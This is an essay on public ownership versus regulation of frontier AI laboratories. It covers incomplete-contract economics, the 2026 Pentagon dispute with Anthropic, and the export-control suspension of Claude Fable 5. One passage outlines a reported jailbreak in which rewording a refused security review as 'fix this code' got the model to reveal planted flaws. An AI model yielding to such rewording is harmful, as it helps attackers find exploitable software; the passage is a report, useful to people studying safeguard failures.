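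Anthropic can probably pay for its computing contracts for now. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand in October. A government that followed Schneier's plan would be in a worse position, because it would take over laboratories only after they had failed in the market, quite possibly because they could not pay for their computers. It would then have to renegotiate the laboratories' contracts or use taxpayers' money to pay for them. This would cost more if the government also wanted the laboratories to sell less and do more safety research.

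The other risk is that staff leave, since a government that buys a company cannot make its employees stay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 staff in June 2026, according to a brief online digest, Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026). Its rivals would gladly hire many of them. Employees who own shares would have a particular reason to leave if the government paid nothing for the company, as Ackerman recommends.

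Ordinary civil service pay could not compete with such offers. Some AI safety institutes hired well on government salaries, but they were recruiting testers for small organisations with an unusual public mission. Keeping thousands of engineers after an unwelcome takeover would be much harder. The government could instead hire a contractor to run the laboratory, as it does at Los Alamos, and the contractor could pay closer to market rates. But voters might object to a public laboratory paying some staff many times the president's salary.

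Secrecy rules could drive out researchers even if the pay were good. American security clearances are normally open only to citizens, and many researchers at American AI companies come from abroad. Those who qualified might wait months for approval and then be unable to publish their work or discuss it with friends at other laboratories. The government could admit foreign researchers to some of the work and restrict the weights and the most sensitive methods to a smaller group. That would keep more of the staff but give up some of the protection against spying that Aschenbrenner thinks only a state can provide.

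AI may make staff departures less damaging. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that coding agents already make up much of the talent at frontier laboratories. A government that seized a company would also get its agents, but it would still need people able to decide what the agents should work on and notice when they had done it badly.

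### Leicht's coalition of middle powers

Other democracies have no such company to take over. The United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, and in 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models while everyone else released 13, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht thinks that the Europeans who have hoped to persuade a laboratory to move misunderstand the business, because a frontier developer depends on huge computing sites and American capital markets, which would not move with its engineers.

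*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes what a coalition of liberal democracies would need to build at the frontier, starting from nothing. The essay appeared days after Washington used export controls to shut down Fable 5, cutting off America's allies along with everyone else. Leicht's coalition would exclude the United States, which would lead Belfield's partnership. The coalition would spend about $500 billion over four years and acquire about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, figures Leicht calls educated guesses.

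Ideally the members would be the EU, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. Leicht doubts that the UK, Japan or South Korea would risk their relations with Washington, so the project would more likely begin with the EU, Canada and Australia. Every member would hand over its money at the start, with no right to take it back. The coalition would put the money into a new company that worked like existing frontier laboratories and hired their engineers at high pay. Each government would appoint one person to deal with the company, so that ministers did not interfere directly.

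The budget of $125 billion a year is about the right size, somewhat more than the average cost of Anthropic's five largest computing deals. Three million Blackwells may be too few. They are equal to about 7 million H100s, or four times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but OpenAI has been roughly quadrupling its computing power each year and could reach that total before the coalition had opened its first data centre.

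Leicht names several obstacles:

- Treasuries would have to borrow for a speculative project with no clear way to earn the money back. Leicht would defend it as a strategic asset, like an aircraft carrier, which nobody expects to make a profit.
- The United States could block the sale of chips. It could also deny the project American coding agents, without which the engineers would work much more slowly.
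- Washington could retaliate elsewhere, for example with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence, or offer one member a good deal to leave.
- Delay would be costly. Leicht expects the price to rise by at least $100 billion if governments take six months to agree.

The coalition could bargain using its members' strengths in the chip supply chain, like the allies in Belfield's plan. The blogger guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, points out that the Netherlands gained almost no influence from ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, since Washington could apply pressure on security, finance and trade. guywj suggests that the middle powers first combine their supply-chain strengths to demand access to American models, and build their own only if that fails. Bargaining first would test the coalition's unity before anyone had spent $500 billion.

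*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (November 2025) is more hopeful. It concludes that middle powers could probably produce frontier models within a few years by pooling the computing power they have, plan or could soon obtain, but it predates the large spending increases of 2026. Leicht expects that the moonshot will not happen, and would rather see allies build data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access to those companies' models.

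A government might try to spend less by staying a few months behind the leaders and publishing its models' weights. Leicht argues that an independent project would cost almost as much as one at the frontier, while one that copied the leaders would fail if they stopped releasing their best models. Publishing the weights could also worsen security, because terrorists and hostile states would get each dangerous ability a few months after the leading companies developed it.

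Even a successful coalition would give its members less control than its cost suggests. Leicht wants governments to leave the company alone as far as possible, because that is how the existing laboratories succeeded. The irrevocable upfront payment would help keep members from leaving, but it would also prevent their parliaments from restraining the project in the usual way, by refusing to fund it the next year.

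## Whether ownership gives powers that rules and contracts do not

A government that could afford a frontier laboratory might not need to own one, because it could write its requirements into a law or a contract with a private company. If those requirements covered every situation in advance, a company that met them would behave just like a public laboratory, and ownership would add nothing. The economic case for ownership therefore depends on the situations that the requirements do not cover.

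### Incomplete contracts

In the summer of 1983, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart were trying to explain why one firm would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, recalls that they had been thinking of contracts as complete, when real ones are ambiguous and leave out important things. Someone has to decide what happens when the contract doesn't specify it. Grossman and Hart called the right to make these decisions a residual control right, and concluded that owning an asset means holding the residual control rights over it.

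Hart's example is a power plant next to a coal mine. The plant signs a long-term contract for coal, but nobody can list every impurity that might matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because bringing coal from another mine would cost the plant a great deal. Economists call this "hold-up". If the plant's owner had bought the mine, they could have ordered its manager to dig low-ash coal and dismissed anyone in that job who refused.

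Buying the mine has a drawback too, because the manager, now an employee, has less reason to look for better ways to run it. Trying one requires permission, and the gains have to be shared. Ownership also achieves little if nobody else can run the mine, because the manager can then demand a huge raise. A government that bought an AI laboratory might have the same problem. It would control the weights, but the researchers could still refuse to train the next model.

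Contracts and rules for frontier AI are likely to have many gaps, because even developers do not know what their next model will be able to do. For example, Anthropic's proposed definition of a critical safety incident did not clearly cover the July break-ins, although the people who drafted it knew the industry very well.

But a government, unlike a power plant, can fill a gap by passing a law or issuing an order, as one did when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5. A state therefore has some residual control over private laboratories without owning them. An owner can give faster and more detailed orders than a regulator can. It can tell a team this afternoon to keep a safeguard or repeat a test, without finding a statute that allows the order or preparing to defend it in court.

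### Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, use this idea to work out when a government should run a service itself. Their main example is a prison. Its manager can put effort into two things that the contract does not cover:

- Effort *e* goes into cutting costs. It saves *c(e)* but lowers the quality of the service by *b(e)*, for instance because the manager hires cheaper guards.
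- Effort *i* goes into improving the service. The improvement is worth *β(i)*, after subtracting what it costs to carry out.

The effort costs the manager *e + i*. The socially best levels of effort maximise *c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*, but the manager maximises something else, which depends on who owns the prison.

| Owner | What the manager maximises |
|---|---|
| The manager, as a private contractor | *c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i* |
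| The government | *½λ[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i* |

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps the whole saving, so the damage *b(e)* does not appear in the first formula. The owner gets only half the value of an improvement, because the government has to agree to pay for it and the model assumes the two sides split the gain equally.

A public manager needs the government's approval for either kind of change, so any damage affects the decision. But the manager's reward is smaller. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, measures how hard the manager is to replace. If *λ* is 1, nobody else can carry out the manager's ideas, and the manager gets half their value. If *λ* is close to 0, the government can hire someone else to carry them out, and the manager gets almost nothing.

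A private owner cuts costs too much and improves quality too little, while a public manager does too little of both. Private provision always costs less, but its quality may be better or worse. Public provision is better when the harm from cutting costs is almost as large as the savings, and either quality improvements matter little or public staff have nearly as much reason to make them as a private owner does.

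Hart and colleagues conclude that private companies should make weapons, because innovation is very important and the government can specify in a contract how a weapon must perform. They would keep foreign policy, the police and the armed forces public. If a company owned the nuclear arsenal, it could threaten to withhold the weapons in an emergency unless the government paid more. A general could try something similar, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion, whereas it could not act against a company until the company broke its contract.

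Frontier AI shares features with both cases. Innovation matters as much as it does in weapons, but a buyer cannot specify safe behaviour as precisely as the range of a missile, and a company with a decisive lead could do great harm by withholding its system. Under the model, private development is therefore better if good tests exist and several companies offer similar systems, while public ownership is better if the tests are poor and one company is far ahead.

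Competition strengthens the case for private ownership when customers can judge quality and switch to a competitor. Customers can tell whether an AI model writes good code, but they can hardly tell whether its developer has accepted a 1% chance of a disaster, and most of the victims might not be customers.

The model also applies to a state that only regulates, because Hart and colleagues point out that a regulatory policy is itself a kind of incomplete contract. They add that physical ownership matters less than the right to use the asset. A government that owned a prison but let a company run it for some years would give up residual control for that time. The same would happen at a public AI laboratory if its contractor were free to run it as it chose. Leicht recommends roughly that arrangement for a coalition of middle powers.

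### Williamson's argument about loyalty

In this model the weak incentives of public employees are a defect, but another economist, Oliver Williamson, thought them useful for a few tasks. In his 1999 article *Public and Private Bureaucracies*, he argued that foreign affairs, his main example, requires "probity" from the state, meaning loyalty and honesty in carrying out the work. A diplomat who earned a bonus for every treaty would have a reason to sign bad ones and hide doubts about them. A fixed salary and a secure job remove much of that temptation, though they also make an organisation more expensive and slower to change.

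Williamson did not think most public services needed this, and much of an AI company's work does not need it either. His argument is better for having public employees operate AI in intelligence and war than for having them train a model that millions of people will use for programming.

Secure jobs may make a laboratory's human staff more honest, but they don't make its AI agents more reliable, and those agents already do a growing share of the work.

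### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. An AI laboratory can save $200 million by skipping a safeguard, but this adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the public $50 billion. That is an average loss of $500 million, so skipping the safeguard leaves society $300 million worse off. The laboratory can also develop an innovation that costs $100 million and is worth $400 million, a net gain of $300 million. Society does best if the laboratory keeps the safeguard and develops the innovation.

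A private owner keeps the $200 million saved by skipping the safeguard. The owner also keeps half the innovation's value, which leaves $100 million after costs. The owner therefore skips the safeguard and pursues the innovation. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the net public gain is zero.

A state manager has to ask before skipping the safeguard, and a government that cares about the public refuses. The manager would receive 20% of the innovation's value, or $80 million, which corresponds to a *λ* of 0.4. This is less than the $100 million in effort and trouble that the innovation would cost the manager. The manager therefore neither skips the safeguard nor innovates, and the net public gain is again zero.

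Suppose the government fines private laboratories $500 million when it catches them without the safeguard. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine is $250 million, which is more than a laboratory would save by skipping the safeguard. With a 20% chance, the expected fine is $100 million, which is less than it would save.

| Arrangement | Skips the safeguard | Innovates | Net public gain |
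|---|---|---|---|
| Private laboratory, no fine | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| State laboratory | No | No | 0 |
| Private laboratory, 50% chance of a fine | No | Yes | $300 million |
| Private laboratory, 20% chance of a fine | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The fine works if the chance of detection is above 40%. A regulator whose inspectors often miss violations could raise the fine, which would have to exceed $1 billion if the chance of detection were 20%. It could also make the laboratory pay for any accident, but a laboratory unable to pay $20 billion would still gain by skipping the safeguard, because bankruptcy would limit what it paid.

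If the government can recognise a promising innovation, it can pay the manager to develop it, and the state laboratory also reaches $300 million. The comparison then depends on whether officials are better at noticing missing safeguards or at choosing research.

The first two rows tie only because of the numbers chosen. If the chance of an accident were 2%, the private laboratory would leave society $500 million worse off, and the state laboratory would be clearly better. If instead the innovation were worth $450 million, the private laboratory would come out $50 million ahead.

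The example also departs from the 1997 model, which assumes that cutting costs never does more harm than the money it saves. Hart and colleagues called this an important assumption and said that the opposite case was easy to analyse. The opposite case is probably more relevant to frontier AI, because a cheap safeguard may prevent an enormous loss. In that case, the power to refuse a dangerous cost cut is worth more.

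### A state that is racing

So far the government has cared only about its own public's gains and losses. Suppose it is also racing another country, and that skipping the safeguard would finish the model a few months sooner. If the government values that lead at $400 million, the benefits total $600 million against an expected loss of $500 million, so it tells the manager to skip the safeguard. It would do so for any lead it valued at more than $300 million.

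If the lead is real and worth that much, skipping the safeguard is the right decision. But the rival government can reason the same way. If both skip it, neither gets ahead, and each country has an expected net loss of $300 million. The state laboratory still does not innovate, so it now does worse than a private laboratory that nobody fines.

Regulation may not help much here, because a racing government could also stop collecting the fines. Hart and colleagues consider officials who take bribes or reward their supporters, but a government may race without being corrupt, because it honestly overestimates the lead or forgets that the rival will respond.

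The safeguard is more likely to stay in place if someone who gets no credit for winning has the power to require it. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board would have that power inside a national project, and an independent regulator could have it over private companies.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over the military's use of Claude tested how much control a government has over a model it pays to use but does not own. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations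 and foreign intelligence analysis.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave.

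Pentagon officials objected to a supplier having any veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company in real time whenever they needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

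Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) defends the Pentagon by arguing that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that people accountable to voters should set the terms of war. Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, but disputed whether it had to supply a product for uses it considered unsafe.

The contract already included the two bans, so the dispute began because the government wanted to change the terms, not because the contract had not covered the issue. Hart and colleagues expect a contractor to be powerful when the government wants such a change, but Anthropic had little leverage over the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers were available, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one.

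### The threat of the Defense Production Act

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

This would have gone beyond the act's familiar use of putting a government order ahead of other customers' orders. Anthropic was already willing to sell Claude to the Pentagon, but Hegseth wanted to dictate the terms. Imposing new terms might have required no new engineering for the version of Claude that the Pentagon already had. Lin, the judge in the California case, found that the military usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Forcing the company to train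 a new version in a particular way would have been much harder, because the government would have needed Anthropic's researchers to cooperate.

Hegseth did not carry out this threat, so neither court that heard the dispute had to decide whether the act would have allowed it. If the threat had worked, the state would have gained one of an owner's most important powers over Claude without buying any shares.

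### The two designations

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the laws differ in whose conduct can create the risk.

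| Law | Who can create the risk | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of Title 10 | An "adversary" | Federal district court in California | Struck down, 27 August 2026 |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | "Any person" | D.C. Circuit appeals court | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

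Lin also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Days before he called Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The government later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

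In the Washington case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit judges had refused in April to suspend the other designation while they considered it, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. They weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

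In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and they held that this requires no bad motive because the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could alter a deployed model, but the Pentagon would need new versions, and Anthropic would decide how to train each one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also cited times when Claude had refused government users' requests.

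Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining each use of Claude separately. They treated the lack of advance notice as harmless because Anthropic later made its case to Hegseth and lost. They also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported regulation.

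Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive and subversive acts, because the law lists it alongside sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being considered a national security threat under the law.

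The majority's best point is that no contract can specify everything about a future version of a model, so the company that trains it has residual control over how it will behave. But this is true of every supplier that trains its own models. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A model that the government trained itself would also be a black box.

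*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, raises the question of how far this reasoning extends. A cloud company that would cut off service over an unpaid bill can also deny the government a function, but nobody would normally call it a security threat.

The September ruling has a narrower practical effect than Trump's original order. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

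On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's argument that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials took a similar view.

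The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

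### What ownership would have changed

If the government had owned Anthropic in February 2026, it would not have had to negotiate over a usage policy. The official in charge could have dropped both bans and told the staff how to train the next version of Claude. The designations let the Pentagon stop using Claude, but not use it as it wished.

Staff at a state laboratory might still have refused the government's demand. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. If researchers at rival companies felt strongly enough to do that, some of Anthropic's own would probably have resigned over the same demand if they had worked for the state. Hart's point about the irreplaceable mine manager applies here, although the government could have kept using the models it already had.

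The Pentagon could also get much of what it wanted by changing suppliers. As of September, it expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A switch within months suggests that the Pentagon depended less on Claude than a power plant depends on the mine next door. Ownership would matter more if only one company had a model that the government needed. Mythos came closer to being such a model, and the government kept working with Anthropic on it even while calling the company a risk.

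Changing suppliers has not clearly removed the limits, however. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Similarly worded limits can differ in important ways, and in an internal memo Amodei reportedly dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater". But if the limits are similar, the quarrel with Anthropic was less about the uses than about who would have the final say over them, which is the right an owner has.

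It is hard to see how government ownership would have made Claude more secure. It would have prevented a company from withholding the next version, which is a reasonable military concern, but it would not have made the weights harder to steal or Claude reliable enough to control weapons. If Anthropic was right that Claude was too unreliable for that use, dropping the ban would have increased the danger of the model acting outside its permitted bounds. Ownership would have reduced this danger only if the government had tested Claude better than Anthropic did and acted on the results.

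The surveillance ban limited what the state could do to its own citizens. Under public ownership, officials could have removed it without anyone else's agreement, so the main effect of ownership in this dispute would have been fewer limits on the state. Thayer can fairly reply that elected officials, not a company, should decide the limits. But Congress could write both bans into law, which would bind a public laboratory as well as every contractor. Until it does, a promise to use AI only in lawful ways gives Americans no more protection than existing law.

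### Control that changes hands

Ownership does not have to be permanent or complete. In the same lecture, Hart describes work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton on how an investor and a manager might share control of a company. Under some assumptions, the best arrangement leaves the manager in charge while the company does well and gives the investor control if it does badly. Contracts between start-ups and venture capitalists often work this way. For example, the investor may gain control of the board if earnings fall below an agreed level.

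A government could write something similar into a contract or a licence for frontier AI. The company would normally run its own laboratory. If a thief copied the weights, or a model failed an agreed safety test, a public body would take over certain decisions, such as whether training could continue, until the company had fixed the problem. This would give the state an owner's power when it most needed it, while leaving the company its reasons to innovate most of the time.

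This works only if both sides, and if necessary a court, can tell whether the agreed event has happened. A fall in earnings is easy to check, but a model's dangerous abilities are not, and a company might be slow to report a theft. A narrow list of events would miss unforeseen dangers, while a broad phrase such as "a serious risk to national security" would leave the decision largely to officials. Much can depend on such a phrase. In the Pentagon dispute, two courts looked at largely the same facts and disagreed about whether the government had gone too far.

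## What governments achieved by rules alone in 2026

The Pentagon could stop only its own use of Claude, but the US Commerce Department could stop other people's use too. In June 2026 the department sent Anthropic a letter that cut off every customer in the world from two of the company's models, although the government owned no part of Anthropic. The European Union gained strong powers over the same companies in August, but by early December it had only asked them questions.

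### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 was for a small number of partners who would use it to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set these to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would usually still get nothing useful for an attack.

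Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and sells access to its models, soon reported a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, was the only outside expert known to have read their report. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she says that the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added code in which they had planted new ones, and asked the models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". With several more steps by hand, they turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. In theory, an attacker could compare the repaired code with the original to find a flaw, then exploit it wherever nobody had repaired it yet.

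The finding reached the government within days. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* cites a Politico source who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5. Amodei joined three calls and argued that the officials had misunderstood a narrow fault. Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter at 5:21 that afternoon.

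The government said it was concerned that Fable 5 could help people carry out cyberattacks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product before safety. A White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that five other companies had also found the workaround, and that it unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

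Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that officials had given it only spoken evidence. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also argued that nobody can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow faults would essentially end new releases across the industry. In later tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

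Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake in this answer, but Moussouris's account supports it. Defenders of the order can reply that a safeguard that fails on a harmless task may also fail on a harmful one. To settle the point, thezvi suggests that testers take real code with an unpatched flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot, and try to attack it using Fable 5 and the reported method. If they did better than people using GPT-5.5, the jailbreak would be dangerous.

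### How a rule about foreigners became a global shutdown

Lutnick used the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in California who hands restricted designs to a French colleague has legally exported them to France. The department can also write to a single company to tell it that it now needs a licence for a particular item. Rozenshtein notes that the department had previously used such "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

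The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign researchers. Jimmy Goodrich, an expert at the University of California, complained in Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* that the letter stopped even the company's Canadian and British staff from doing research.

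The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its business customers could not easily have separated users by nationality either. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, warns that a company's internal tools and automated agents might send a foreign employee's request to a restricted model without the employee choosing it.

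Lutnick apparently wanted this result. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted by thezvi, Amodei told him on the phone that the order meant the model could not remain available, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." No statute plainly allowed the department to recall a dangerous model, so it used a rule about foreigners to achieve the same effect.

The legal argument has weak points. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreigners from all countries and named no military use.

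A bigger difficulty is that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the rules, said in 2016 that potential access alone does not release a technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

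The government's best reply is that a rival can use distillation, putting a huge number of questions to a model and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, giving access to it arguably gives away some of the technology. But the same regulations do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can work backwards from the program to its source code. The Harvard essay concludes that the possibility of copying a model through its answers should not make access a deemed export either.

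Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and found the legal basis at least plausible on its face. Some answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop a cyberweapon. That could justify blocking those answers, but it is harder to see how it justifies blocking a French novelist who wants help with a plot. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export rules to remote access, which suggests its members doubted the existing rules went that far. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

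A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on 23 June. Anthropic had taken the Pentagon to court, but this time it complied and negotiated. Litigation would have left it without its best product for longer while it was preparing to go public. A regulator with a doubtful legal argument can therefore still get its way if delay would do the company too much harm.

### The terms of release

On 26 June Lutnick eased the order for Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the new letter, which dropped the licence requirement for a list of trusted partners (major American companies and government agencies), their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

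In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and share its reports on attackers with the government before publishing them. It will also set up teams to work on research priorities it has in common with the government and provide a large amount of computing power for government testing.

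Those last two commitments gave the state a little influence over what the company works on, which regulation seldom does. But they are promises made under pressure, and Anthropic described them in its own words and gave no figures for staff or computing power.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often than before. The company says that researchers from CAISI, the government testing unit now called CAISSI, examined both the earlier safeguards, which had prompted the order, and the new ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

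The shutdown also harmed security. Mythos 5's users had been repairing software with it, and they lost access for two weeks. According to thezvi, the administration refused a British request for an exemption, which shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the bodies that had tested Fable 5 before its release. Alex Stamos, a security expert who organised a protest letter, said companies were signing backup contracts with non-American suppliers because they could no longer rely on access to American models.

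### What experts told the government

Accounts differ over how much technical advice officials had before they acted. Nairametrics' *Amazon CEO's complaint triggered block on Anthropic AI models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that security researchers began independently testing Amazon's claims before officials approached Anthropic. The finding also reached the National Security Agency, which has many people able to judge it, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's team met Trump officials to unwind the Fable export ban*.

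Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done this analysis, he said such work belonged to CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter does not need their formal agreement.

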